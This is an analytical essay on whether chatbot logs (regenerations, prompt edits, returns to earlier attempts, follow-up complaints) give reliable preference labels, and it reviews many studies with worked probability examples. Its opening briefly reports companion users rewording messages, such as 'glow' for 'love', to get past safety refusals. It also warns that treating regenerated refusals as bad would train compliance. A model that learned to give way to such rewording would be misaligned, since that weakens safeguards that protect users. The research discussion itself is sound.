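People with AI companions have more reason to stay after a refusal, and they seem to look for ways around it. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo et al., 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, using Reddit discussions, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Many interviewees changed how they spoke to their companion to avoid refusals. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" so as not to trigger the safety system. Others wrote standing instructions for the model or moved their companion to another company's chatbot. The survey listed regenerating as one of eight ways to steer a companion, but respondents relied more on written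 guidelines and on asking the companion to behave differently.

So people do respond to refusals, but neither study shows that they often do so by regenerating. Regenerating a refusal shows that the user wanted an answer, but the refusal can still be correct. If someone regenerates a refusal to explain how to make a poison, a rule that marks the refusal as bad trains the model to comply.

At least some people press regenerate because of technical failures. In a forum post titled *Extend*, a ChatGPT user reports regularly regenerating GPT-4 answers because of server problems. ChatGPT then asked whether the new response was better or worse than the first, which the user had never seen, so the user asked OpenAI to add an "other" option. A second post, *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, describes the same question appearing after network errors. The software developer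 who wrote it points out that users might think ChatGPT is asking about speed. If so, a click on "better" would mean only that the second answer had arrived.

Two posts can't show how common this was, and the second post's claim that OpenAI trained on the replies was only a guess. But this is a problem for anyone who builds preference pairs from such a log. If the server produced nothing, the log contains an error and the developer can discard the pair. A dropped connection on the user's side is harder to detect, because the server may have finished an answer that never reached the screen. The log then holds two complete answers with a press of the regenerate button between them, just as it would if the user had read the first answer and rejected it.

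### Curiosity, extra versions and checking

Curiosity is a plausible reason to press regenerate, but evidence for it is hard to find. Amazon's Cloudscape Design System describes regeneration as a way to explore alternative responses, so at least some designers expect people to use it that way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use and cites earlier research that lists unpredictable replies among the design features that may encourage such use. If people come back partly because they can't predict the reply, some of them probably press regenerate for the same reason, but the study didn't count how often people pressed it.

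There is firmer evidence that people want several versions. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, forum user ZhurinovBeket describes always using the button to generate several answers and choose among them. Someone who works this way may decide to press it before reading the first answer, so only their final choice, not the press, carries information about that answer's quality.

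In the post, a user complains that ChatGPT had begun to replace the old answer with the new one. A reply suggests typing "regenerate" as a message instead, which keeps both answers visible. In another thread, *The 'Regenerate' button has disappeared*, users who had lost the button recommend opening the last prompt in the editor and resubmitting it unchanged. A developer who counts only button presses would miss both kinds of retry. The first looks like a new message and the second like a prompt edit, though the developer could detect the second by comparing the old and new prompts.

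Motives can also blend. One user in the same thread writes, "It takes multiple times for the AI to give me the perfect text". This person rejects each draft because they want a perfect one, so the rejected drafts aren't necessarily bad.

Even a typed request can be hard to classify. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* has a category for users who try again without explaining what was wrong. One of its examples is a person who asked for 20 summer camp themes, then "20 more" creative ones, then "20 more" again. The last request falls in this category, but the person may have disliked the first 40 themes or may just have wanted more.

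People often run the same prompt repeatedly when generating images. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) analysed nearly six million prompts from CivitAI, a website where people share images and modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They report that exact repeats made up 40–50% of submissions each month, but their monthly counts imply that the share rose from 40% in October 2023 to 55% in April 2024.

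About 47% of the users repeated prompts in every month they were active, and this group wrote 72% of the distinct prompts. Heavy users have more chances to repeat prompts, and the dataset may overstate deliberate repetition because a single request can produce several images with the same prompt. Even so, treating each repeat as a rejection would make little sense here, because it would imply that the site failed its most active users most consistently.

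How often people retry also depends on what the interface makes easy. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (2023) compares users of Stable Diffusion with users of Pick-a-Pic, which produced a new image for the same prompt whenever someone rated the last one. Pick-a-Pic users tried fewer distinct prompts, and the gap widened the longer people continued. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but one-click variation plausibly replaced rewording. A product may therefore have a higher retry rate because retrying is easier, even if its answers are no worse.

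The evidence is weakest for the idea that people regenerate to check a prompt's stability, meaning how similar its outputs are. *PrompTHis* (2024) describes a tool that maps the images a user has made and groups those that came from the same prompt. All the participants agreed that the grouping made them more aware of a prompt's stability. This shows that people value the information once a tool displays it, but not that they regenerate to get it, let alone that chatbot users do.

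A chatbot user might press regenerate to check an answer. Someone who asks for the date of a treaty, for example, might want to see whether the date changes. The user has a little more reason to trust both answers if they match, and reason to doubt both if they don't. Either way, the user hasn't rejected the first answer in favour of the second.

### How much can one press reveal?

Since several motives produce the same press, a developer can treat the presses in a log as a mixture and ask what share of them follow bad answers. Here, a bad answer means one that the user would call unsatisfactory. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a regenerated answer is bad:

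P(bad | press) = P(press | bad) × P(bad) / [P(press | bad) × P(bad) + P(press | good) × P(good)]

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and users regenerate 30% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, users would regenerate 600 of the 2,000 bad ones and 400 of the 8,000 good ones, so 60% of the regenerated answers would be bad.

Now suppose that curiosity raises the rate for good answers from 5% to 10%. The 600 presses on bad answers stay the same, but good answers now receive 800. The probability that a regenerated answer is bad falls to 600/1,400, or 0.43. Good answers are so much more numerous that a small change in how often people regenerate them matters a lot. (Curious users would regenerate a few more of the bad answers as well. If curiosity acts independently of quality, the probability is 0.46 instead of 0.43.)

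Treating every regenerated answer as bad, as Chai did in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, would mislabel 40% of them in the first case and 57% in the second. Regenerated answers would still be bad more often than answers overall, of which only 20% are bad.

Preference pairs hold up somewhat better. Suppose the second answer beats a bad first answer 80% of the time and is otherwise a coin toss. With little curiosity, the label "second beats first" is right with probability

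0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68

If curiosity prompts more of the regenerations, the label is right with probability 0.43 × 0.80 + 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.63. Label noise, the share of pairs with the wrong winner, is therefore 32% in the first case and 37% in this one.

The coin-toss assumption slightly overstates how often the label is right. Because both answers are sampled from the same probabilities, the second must beat the first half the time across all first answers, whether or not users regenerate them. If second answers beat the bad 20% of first answers 80% of the time, they can beat the good ones only 42.5% of the time. With that correction, the label is right 65% of the time if curiosity prompts few regenerations and 59% if it prompts more.

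The result also depends on how good the model is and how readily people respond to bad answers. The table still uses the simpler coin-toss assumption.

| Invented case | Bad answers | Press rate for bad answers | Press rate for good answers | Regenerated answer is bad | "Second beats first" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little curiosity | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.60 | 68% |
| More curiosity | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.43 | 63% |
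| Fewer people regenerate bad answers | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.33 | 60% |
| Better model | 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.24 | 57% |

The third case has some support from Kim and colleagues, who found that repetition made up only 9.4% of reactions to bad answers. Pressing a button takes less effort than typing, so the real rate could be higher. The last case is more troubling for developers because, as a model improves, a larger share of the remaining presses comes from people who had no complaint. The same labelling rule therefore becomes less accurate even if users behave as before.

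Splitting the log by context can help explain why people press regenerate. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* describes a similar problem in a creative assistant, where 44.4% of chat users reworded their requests, against 33.1% of people browsing its gallery of designs. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that chat worked worse, because most chat users wanted to change a design they had just received, for example by making it bluer, while gallery users reworded mainly because a search had failed. The researchers therefore count a reworded request as a failed search only when the system had run a search.

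A developer could sort retries in the same way, separating stories from factual questions and completed answers from failed ones. Each group would have a narrower range of likely motives, though still a mixture. Asking a small random sample of users why they had just pressed the button would give real rates to replace the invented ones.

### When nobody presses the button

Pressing regenerate is weak evidence that an answer was bad, and not pressing it is even weaker evidence that the answer was good. In the first invented case, users leave 9,000 of the 10,000 answers alone, and 1,400 of those (16%) are bad, compared with 20% of all answers.

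Dissatisfied people often give up without pressing regenerate. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people did nothing more about the problem in about a third of cases. This was more common among those who knew little about language models (39% of reactions, against 31% for those who knew more). A developer who treats silence as approval would label all of those bad answers as good.

Others keep replies they don't like. One companion user interviewed by Lee and colleagues excused odd behaviour as "glitches" because the companion is "a digital entity". Some people in that study were also reluctant to control their companions at all. Such a person might keep a disappointing reply because replacing it would feel wrong.

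Users can also miss an error. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study could submit only the mistakes they had noticed, and those were the ones that upset them most. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible false one. They may copy the false answer, thank the model and leave, and the log will look the same as if the answer had been right.

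## Does the answer a user keeps beat the ones before it?

When a user regenerates an answer twice and continues from attempt 3, that attempt is probably the best of the three more often than chance would predict. How much more often depends on why people stop. Some stop because they are tired of trying, and many chat products make it awkward to go back to an earlier attempt, so labeling attempt 3 as better than the other two can be wrong.

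### What users can go back to

After a regeneration, a chat product normally shows the newest attempt, so the user can keep it by doing nothing, while keeping an earlier one takes more work. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, Gemini users click arrows below the response to switch between versions, and they can regenerate only the most recent response. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a coding chatbot that keeps every version and encourages users to switch between them to compare. In Amazon's design, the new attempt replaces the old one, so a user who keeps the new one may have had no choice.

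In August 2026, users reported in *Urgent regression* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that ChatGPT's arrows for switching between attempts had begun disappearing when they reloaded the page. The attempts still existed, and some people recovered them by exporting their data or altering the chat's web address. One user was far into a conversation that continued from one attempt, then found a different version on screen and no way to switch back. Any message they sent next would look like a preference for an attempt they hadn't chosen.

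According to *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, a version history had replaced the arrows by September, and users had to open a new chat to continue from another version. Temporary chats had lost the feature. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a user complains that they can't regenerate earlier answers after sending a new message. A reply advises people not to update their mobile app, because the old version still allows editing. Two people could therefore take the same action on the same day but have different options. Forum complaints can't show how many users this affected, but a developer who doesn't record which interface each person had will mistake choices forced by the interface for free choices.

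Some products also generate answers that the user never sees. Google's *Export Gemini data* says that Gemini writes three drafts for each prompt and displays one by default, but the downloadable data includes all three. Users have to click "Show drafts" to see the other two, and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* says they can do this only for the latest response. A rule that treats the displayed draft as the winner would record two preferences the user never expressed each time they didn't click.

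Showing two drafts side by side avoids most of these problems, partly because users don't have to remember an earlier answer. Google sometimes did this in Bard, as Gemini was then called, and asked users which draft they preferred. According to the announcement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* (2023), users could also choose neither draft or opt out. Undecided users could therefore say so, whereas after a regeneration they usually stay on the newest attempt.

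### Retrying until an answer is good enough

A simple model gives an idea of how often the last attempt is the best. Suppose each attempt's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The user stops at the first attempt that scores 0.7 or above, and gives up after three attempts.

Take 1,000 sessions with at least one regeneration. In all of them, attempt 1 scored below 0.7.

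- In 300 sessions, attempt 2 scores 0.7 or above and the user stops. Attempt 2 must be the best, because attempt 1 scored less than 0.7.
- In the other 700, the user tries again. Attempt 3 reaches 0.7 in 210 of these sessions, and again it must be the best.
- In the remaining 490, all three attempts score below 0.7 and the user gives up. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the last one is best in about 163 sessions.

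The last attempt is therefore the best in 673 of the 1,000 sessions:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 1/3 ≈ 0.67

Picking an attempt at random would find the best one in 38% of these sessions. The last attempt is the best one more often than that because people tend to stop when they get a good answer. The model doesn't improve from one attempt to the next.

All the errors come from sessions where the user gave up. The last attempt is best in all 510 sessions that ended with an acceptable answer, but in only a third of the other 490. A developer who can tell the two kinds of session apart, perhaps because satisfied users copied the answer or built on it, can therefore get much more accurate labels.

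Suppose a user regenerates until an answer reaches quality t, but gives up after n attempts. Among sessions with at least one regeneration, the last answer is the best in a fraction 1 − tⁿ⁻¹(n − 1)/n of cases.

| User stops at | Gives up after | Last attempt is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 attempts | 83% |
| 0.7 | 3 attempts | 67% |
| 0.9 | 3 attempts | 46% |
| 0.7 | 2 attempts | 65% |
| 0.7 | 5 attempts | 81% |

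Demanding users produce the least reliable labels and also regenerate most often. If equal numbers of users had stopping thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and all gave up after three attempts, the last attempt would be the best in 62% of the sessions with a regeneration. That is below the 66% unweighted average of the three groups' rates because the most demanding users contribute the most of these sessions.

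Users may also lower their standards as they go. Suppose someone wants 0.7 from attempt 1, settles for 0.5 from attempt 2 and accepts anything from attempt 3. The answers they accept are worse, but the last attempt is the best in 77% of sessions, more than before, because this user keeps a fairly good second attempt when a stricter user would try again.

A single quality score for each answer can't capture how every user judges them. In *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a forum user says that people often retry when the first answer is partly useful, and that different attempts often contain different valuable sections. Some programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) combined code from several of the alternative suggestions shown by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and one copied a single useful line from a mostly irrelevant suggestion. In such cases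 no attempt beats the others as a whole, and a preference pair between them doesn't record which parts were good.

### Why returning to an earlier attempt is stronger evidence

A user who stays on the last attempt may prefer it, may have forgotten the others, or may not know how to get back to them. A user who returns to attempt 1 from attempt 3 has had all three on screen and made some effort to keep the first.

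In the 1,000 sessions above, the last attempt is best in 673 and an earlier one is best in 327. Suppose that when an earlier attempt is best, 30% of users go back and continue from it, and that when the last attempt is best, 1% go back and continue from a worse one by mistake. That makes 98 correct returns and 7 mistaken ones, so a return identifies the best attempt 93% of the time. Of the 895 users who stay on the last attempt, 666 (74%) have the best one.

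Those return rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the interface. But a choice against the default is less likely to be an accident, as when a search user skips a high result and clicks a lower one. In search, the rule that users prefer a result they clicked later to one they clicked earlier was the least reliable of the five that Joachims and colleagues tested.

Returns to earlier attempts have drawbacks as training data. People will go back mainly when an earlier attempt is much better, so the pairs will contain few close decisions. Some will go back only to copy a paragraph and then continue from the last attempt. A product that hides or deletes earlier attempts will produce no returns.

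### Choosing between two answers on the same screen

The order of two answers can matter a great deal even when people see both at once. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to insert the top one, presses Shift-Tab to insert the bottom one, or keeps typing to ignore both. Over three months, 1,642 people made 11,604 choices while doing their own work.

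The software put the completions in random order and waited until both were ready. Neither position had better code on average, so without an order effect each would have won about half the time. The top completion won 86% of the time.

Pressing Tab is easier than pressing Shift-Tab, but Chi and colleagues doubt that people pressed Tab automatically, because the median time to choose the top completion was 6 seconds, compared with 9 for the bottom one. People who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, which would fit with their comparing them. Similarity made no such difference for people who chose the top completion, who may have spent the time reading it and deciding whether it would do.

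Suppose some users take the top completion by default and the rest compare the two fairly, choosing each position half the time. For the top completion to be chosen 86% of the time, as observed, 72% of choices must be defaults, since 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. In every hundred choices, only 14 of the 86 top choices would then come from a comparison, along with all 14 bottom choices. Random order keeps the defaults from favouring either model, but they still don't show which completion is better. A model that won 70% of fair comparisons would win only 56% of the recorded choices.

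Another possibility is that everyone compares the completions but favors the top one. In the Bradley–Terry model, an 86% win rate between equally good answers means the top position adds about 1.8 points of reward. A bottom completion that was better by one point would still lose 69% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices without a term for position would treat most of those losses as evidence of poor quality.

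*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reused the Copilot Arena data but kept only the cases in which the programmer chose the second completion, because people may take the first with little comparison. Annotators judged 30 of these pairs, and their majority verdict matched the programmer's choice in 83% of them. The figure was 70% for choices between chat answers, which came from a different platform. Thirty pairs are too few to show that the filter caused the difference, and short completions may be easier to judge than chat answers.

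People don't always favour one position. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was also random, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. Three language models judging the responses favoured the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Mittal and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two answers changed many of the language models' verdicts. A developer who replaces users' choices with a model's judgement can therefore introduce a new position bias.

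The difference between 86% and 50% may come from people's different goals. A programmer who needs the next few lines can take the first acceptable completion, whereas someone judging two responses has to compare them. A user who regenerates an answer is more like the programmer. But the newest answer is the easiest one to take in a chat, so the bias probably favours the last answer rather than the first.

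Users' beliefs about the order can add to this, as trust bias may in web search. Some participants in *Grounded Copilot* assumed that Copilot ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted.

### How people read before they choose

The mouse and gaze study by Chang and colleagues shows more of what happens before a choice. They recruited 83 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 59. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks, and 27 people did 80% of them. For each task, a worker chose a topic from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation.

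In 695 tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. In the other 641, one model answered, and the worker rated each answer and compared it with the previous one. Workers had to make these judgements before asking another question.

On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, while in the left-hand one their attention moved towards the end of the first line and the start of the next few. They read the left-hand answer faster. They soon reached the end of short answers and reread parts of them, but spent much of their time near the start of long ones. Workers varied widely, and some barely read the answers.

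Chang and colleagues decided whom to exclude partly by how much of the text people looked at, but some participants who barely read still passed this check. Ordinary users probably read less than the participants did, because they have no minimum time to meet and no payment to lose. If they judge an attempt by its opening and then regenerate, the resulting pair is a comparison of two openings. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to write better openings without improving the rest.

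Workers also favoured the answer they had just read, preferring it to the previous one 70% of the time. The two answers responded to different questions, so perhaps the follow-up questions drew better answers. But workers had rarely given different ratings to the answers in a conversation, which is why Chang and colleagues added the forced comparison. When people see little difference between answers, even a slight bias towards the current one could determine their choice. If the same bias applies to regenerated answers, users will often prefer the last one even when it is no better.

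### Can reading behaviour improve the labels?

Chang and colleagues trained several models to predict which of two side-by-side answers a worker had preferred. The behavioural models used measurements such as reading time and how far into the answer the worker got. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and read more of them.

The researchers then tested whether better predictions make better training data. They first trained eight small language models, each with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate all the collected answers. Next they used each predictor's guesses as labels for a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident guesses. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 prompts from before and after the DPO step, on a scale from 1 to 10.

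| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the predictor | Average gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The two main results, 64% accuracy and a gain of 0.35, come from different predictors. Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions slightly more accurate but nearly halved the training gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined predictor learned noise from the gaze data. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gain from mouse data alone is clearly larger than the other four, which are hard to tell apart.

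The 64% may also be a little high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using the whole dataset, including the parts they later used for testing. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%.

Surprisingly, labels guessed from mouse movements did better than the workers' own choices. Chang and colleagues attribute the weak result for the workers' choices to the lack of confidence scores. Without those scores, training on the choices used ordinary DPO, which treats a firm choice the same as a near toss-up. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences more accurately than asking does.

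In a small human evaluation, two workers scored each answer from one of the eight models on 30 prompts. They scored the version trained on mouse and gaze labels 0.38 points higher than the version before DPO. This supports the predictor that combines mouse and gaze data, but the evaluation didn't include the mouse-only predictor behind the 0.35.

The IFLLM study had no regenerate button, so it can't show whether users who regenerate an answer prefer the last one. Its workers also had to compare answers, which chatbot users don't have to do. It is more useful for deciding which pairs to trust. If a long first answer was on screen for 4 seconds and the user never scrolled, they can't have compared it properly with the second. Mouse data is most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll to read them, whereas they may read a short one without moving the mouse.

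### Length and layout

Longer answers take more time to read, so a rule that treats reading time as approval will tend to favour them. Chang and colleagues partly allowed for this by also measuring how far people read as a share of the answer's length. Compared with before DPO, answers were 11% shorter from models trained on mouse labels, 11% shorter from those trained on gaze labels, and 9% shorter from those trained on stated choices, so the mouse data doesn't explain the change.

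Mittal and colleagues found that programmers using chat preferred shorter explanations of code, while language model judges preferred longer ones. A developer who uses such a judge to check logged preferences could therefore throw out correct labels when the user chose the shorter answer.

The evidence on layout is thinner. Chang and colleagues told the models to use bullet points in randomly chosen answers, but knowing which answers had this instruction didn't help them predict what workers preferred. With 695 comparisons, they could have missed a modest effect. Attempts at the same prompt come from the same model, so they will often be closer in length and layout than answers from two different models. When they do differ, a user can judge length and layout at a glance before pressing regenerate again.

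## What does rewording a prompt and trying again reveal?

A prompt edit changes the request, so the new answer may be better only because the user asked for it more clearly.

Suppose a model answers a vague prompt well 40% of the time and a clear version of it 80% of the time. A user who gets a bad answer to the vague prompt is then twice as likely to get a good one by clarifying the wording as by regenerating. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. People rated the results of spelling out a request well above those of repeating it. The label "the new answer beats the old one" is therefore more accurate after an edit than after a regeneration. But the model is the same in both cases, so the extra wins come from the user's wording. Whether the model can learn from them depends on whether it could have inferred the clear request from the vague one.

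The answer to a reworded prompt can sometimes serve as a better answer to the original prompt. For example, a user asks for three causes of the First World War in one sentence each and gets five long paragraphs. The user adds "ONLY three, one sentence each" and gets what they wanted. The original prompt already asked for this, so the edit corrected a misunderstanding, and the new answer is also the better answer to the old prompt.

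In other cases the user's goal changes. A user asks for a lasagne recipe, then remembers that twelve people are coming and edits the prompt to ask for twelve servings. Nothing was wrong with the first recipe. DPO needs both answers to share a prompt, so a developer has to choose one. Using the old prompt trains the model to write recipes for twelve even when the user hasn't asked for that. The pair is correct under the new prompt, but the model learns little from it because the first recipe was never meant to serve twelve.

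### What chains of search queries revealed

Search users reword their queries too, and the 2007 article by Joachims and colleagues tested whether clicks on one query's results can be compared with clicks on another's. The students in phase two of their study typed an average of 2.2 queries per question. The researchers call a series of queries about the same question a query chain. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that page is probably a good result for "oed" as well, which would be hard to learn from clicks within a single list of results.

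The table shows how often each rule's preferences matched the judges', in percent with 95% margins of error, for all three list orders combined.

| Preferred result | Result it beats | Match with judges of abstracts | Match with judges of full pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked in a later query | Skipped in an earlier query | 70.2 ± 9.7 | 68.0 ± 8.4 |
| Clicked last in the chain | Skipped in an earlier query | 68.7 ± 12.6 | 66.2 ± 12.2 |
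| Clicked in a later query | Clicked in an earlier query | 50.6 ± 11.4 | 65.8 ± 11.8 |
| Clicked in a later query | Top result of an earlier query without clicks | 83.9 ± 9.1 | 85.4 ± 8.7 |
| Clicked in a later query | Top two results of an earlier query without clicks | 84.2 ± 6.1 | 84.5 ± 6.1 |
| Google's top result for a later query | Google's top result for an earlier query | 69.4 ± 7.8 | 69.4 ± 7.9 |

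The judges agreed on 82.5% of abstracts and 86.4% of pages, so the rules for queries without clicks did about as well as another judge would have. Students usually looked at the top two results, so someone who clicks neither and rewords the query has probably rejected both. In a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a user who takes nothing from the first answer, rewords the prompt and then copies the second answer.

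The order of the results still mattered for some rules. Preferences for a later click over an earlier skipped result agreed with the judges 84.5% of the time when lists were in normal order but only 54.6% when they were reversed, perhaps because the students had to compare from memory.

The last rule in the table doesn't use clicks and is the closest to assuming that a reworded prompt gets a better answer than the previous prompt did. It was right 69.4% of the time. The same search engine produced both lists, so the results improved because the students had learned to write better queries. Joachims and colleagues advise against training on these preferences because they depend heavily on how good the search engine already is.

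Even the more accurate rules may do worse in a chatbot. The researchers had assigned the questions, so the students had little reason to change their goal halfway through, and it was clear which queries belonged together. A real product has to infer which queries belong together. In early tests on Cornell's library website, software could learn to group queries using shared words, shared results and the time between searches. The researchers left open whether this would work as well on the wider web, and how much people's needs change over a long chain of queries.

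### Sorting what users write next

Many chatbot users write a follow-up message instead of editing the original prompt. Developers of voice assistants had to interpret such messages before chatbots became popular. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction, along with interrupting the assistant and starting a sentence with "I said".

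In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted follow-ups by hand. They started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback:

- 37 rephrasings, in which users said again what they wanted
- 24 requests for clarification, such as "Are you sure?"
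- 18 corrections that explained what was wrong or how to fix it
- 13 complaints that gave no such explanation
- 9 expressions of praise

The researchers suggest that a rephrased prompt could supply a preference pair, because the user starts again as if the first answer didn't exist. They note that this assumes the later answer is better, but they didn't test the assumption. Their own preference training used only corrections and complaints.

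Finding feedback automatically was difficult. A language model flagged 134 passages in the same conversations. Of these, 58 matched the hand-labelled feedback, and the model put only 38 of those in the right category. The researchers point out that many of the mismatches were debatable.

They still found the extracted feedback useful for training. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen answers gave 75%, so selecting the praised ones added little. Adding the negative feedback raised the figure from 78% to 79%.

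Developers also disagree about what to do when the user changes the subject. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a way to detect dissatisfied users in the logs of AI agents, counts an abrupt change of topic as a sign that the user gave up. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) classifies the next prompt as either a refinement, which counts against the answer, or a follow-up, which counts in its favour because the user has achieved their goal. The method in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) ignores new questions and small talk. Ignoring a change of subject is the safest choice, because someone who moves from an email draft to an arithmetic problem may have finished the email or given up on it, and the new message doesn't show which.

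### Writing a better answer to the original prompt

A developer can avoid the mismatch between prompts by keeping the original prompt and having a model write a better answer to it. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations for messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, so the data overrepresents unhappy users.

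For each complaint, the researchers used the conversation up to the disappointing answer as the prompt, and that answer as the loser. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, for example a more precise and less elementary answer. It then wrote a new answer with this summary among its instructions, and the new answer became the winner. This produced 20,281 preference pairs.

Both answers in a pair now share a prompt, but the user never saw the winning one. To check whether the winners fitted the users' wishes, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 500 randomly chosen pairs. It didn't reliably pick the intended winner until they gave it the user's wishes as a checklist. It then picked just over 70% of the winners that GPT-4 had written. The researchers also kept the pairs where it didn't pick the intended winner, so by this check, nearly 30% of the pairs with GPT-4-written winners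 may have no clear winner or the wrong one. The check is rough, since GPT-4 agreed with human judges 57% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Training on the pairs improved Phi 3, a small Microsoft model. Its win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers to a standard prompt is better. Much of this gain probably came from imitating GPT-4, since Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on answers that GPT-4 had written and ranked without any user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better when trained without user feedback (40.6%) than with it (39.4%).

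User feedback made more difference on Shi and colleagues' own test, in which the judge had a checklist of what users had wanted. On that test, LLaMA 3 trained on user feedback won 50.8% of comparisons against the version trained without it and lost 38.0%. The researchers built the test from the most typical preferences for each kind of request, so it can't measure how the model responds to people with unusual preferences.

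### Does the content of a complaint help?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini replace them, either by answering the original prompt from scratch or by revising the old answer after reading the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has more complex requests from real users, averaging 499 tokens compared with 92 for MT-Bench. The researchers used 500 WildBench requests. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

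| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, revised answers | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but hurt in all four WildBench comparisons. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before training.

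Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to act on unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. As in the lasagne example, the training data paired the original prompt with an answer that fitted a later complaint but left out the complaint, so the model had to learn to guess what the user wanted.

The researchers also had a reward model compare the fresh and revised answers. When it saw only the original prompt, it preferred the revised answer in 19% of the LMSYS comparisons and 9% of the WildChat ones. When it also saw the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%, still less than half. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini kept some weaknesses of the old answer when revising it.

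### Is the evaluation at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback does help and that the models used as judges fail to detect this. They first tested this with planted errors. A model took 500 good answers to hard questions and made four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in all, each with a different small change. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts deletes every account instead.

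Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a short comment from a simulated user explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49% to 81%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions, it more often chose the one written without feedback. Even when only the version written with feedback resolved the issue, Gemini chose that version in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

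Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that a model that can't find an error by itself also struggles to recognise the correction. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's answers to the questions with planted errors. Gemini chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had fixed the same error without help, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. Feedback also led to more substantive changes, while the judge seemed to favour improvements in style.

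The experiment with planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. Human checks also agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

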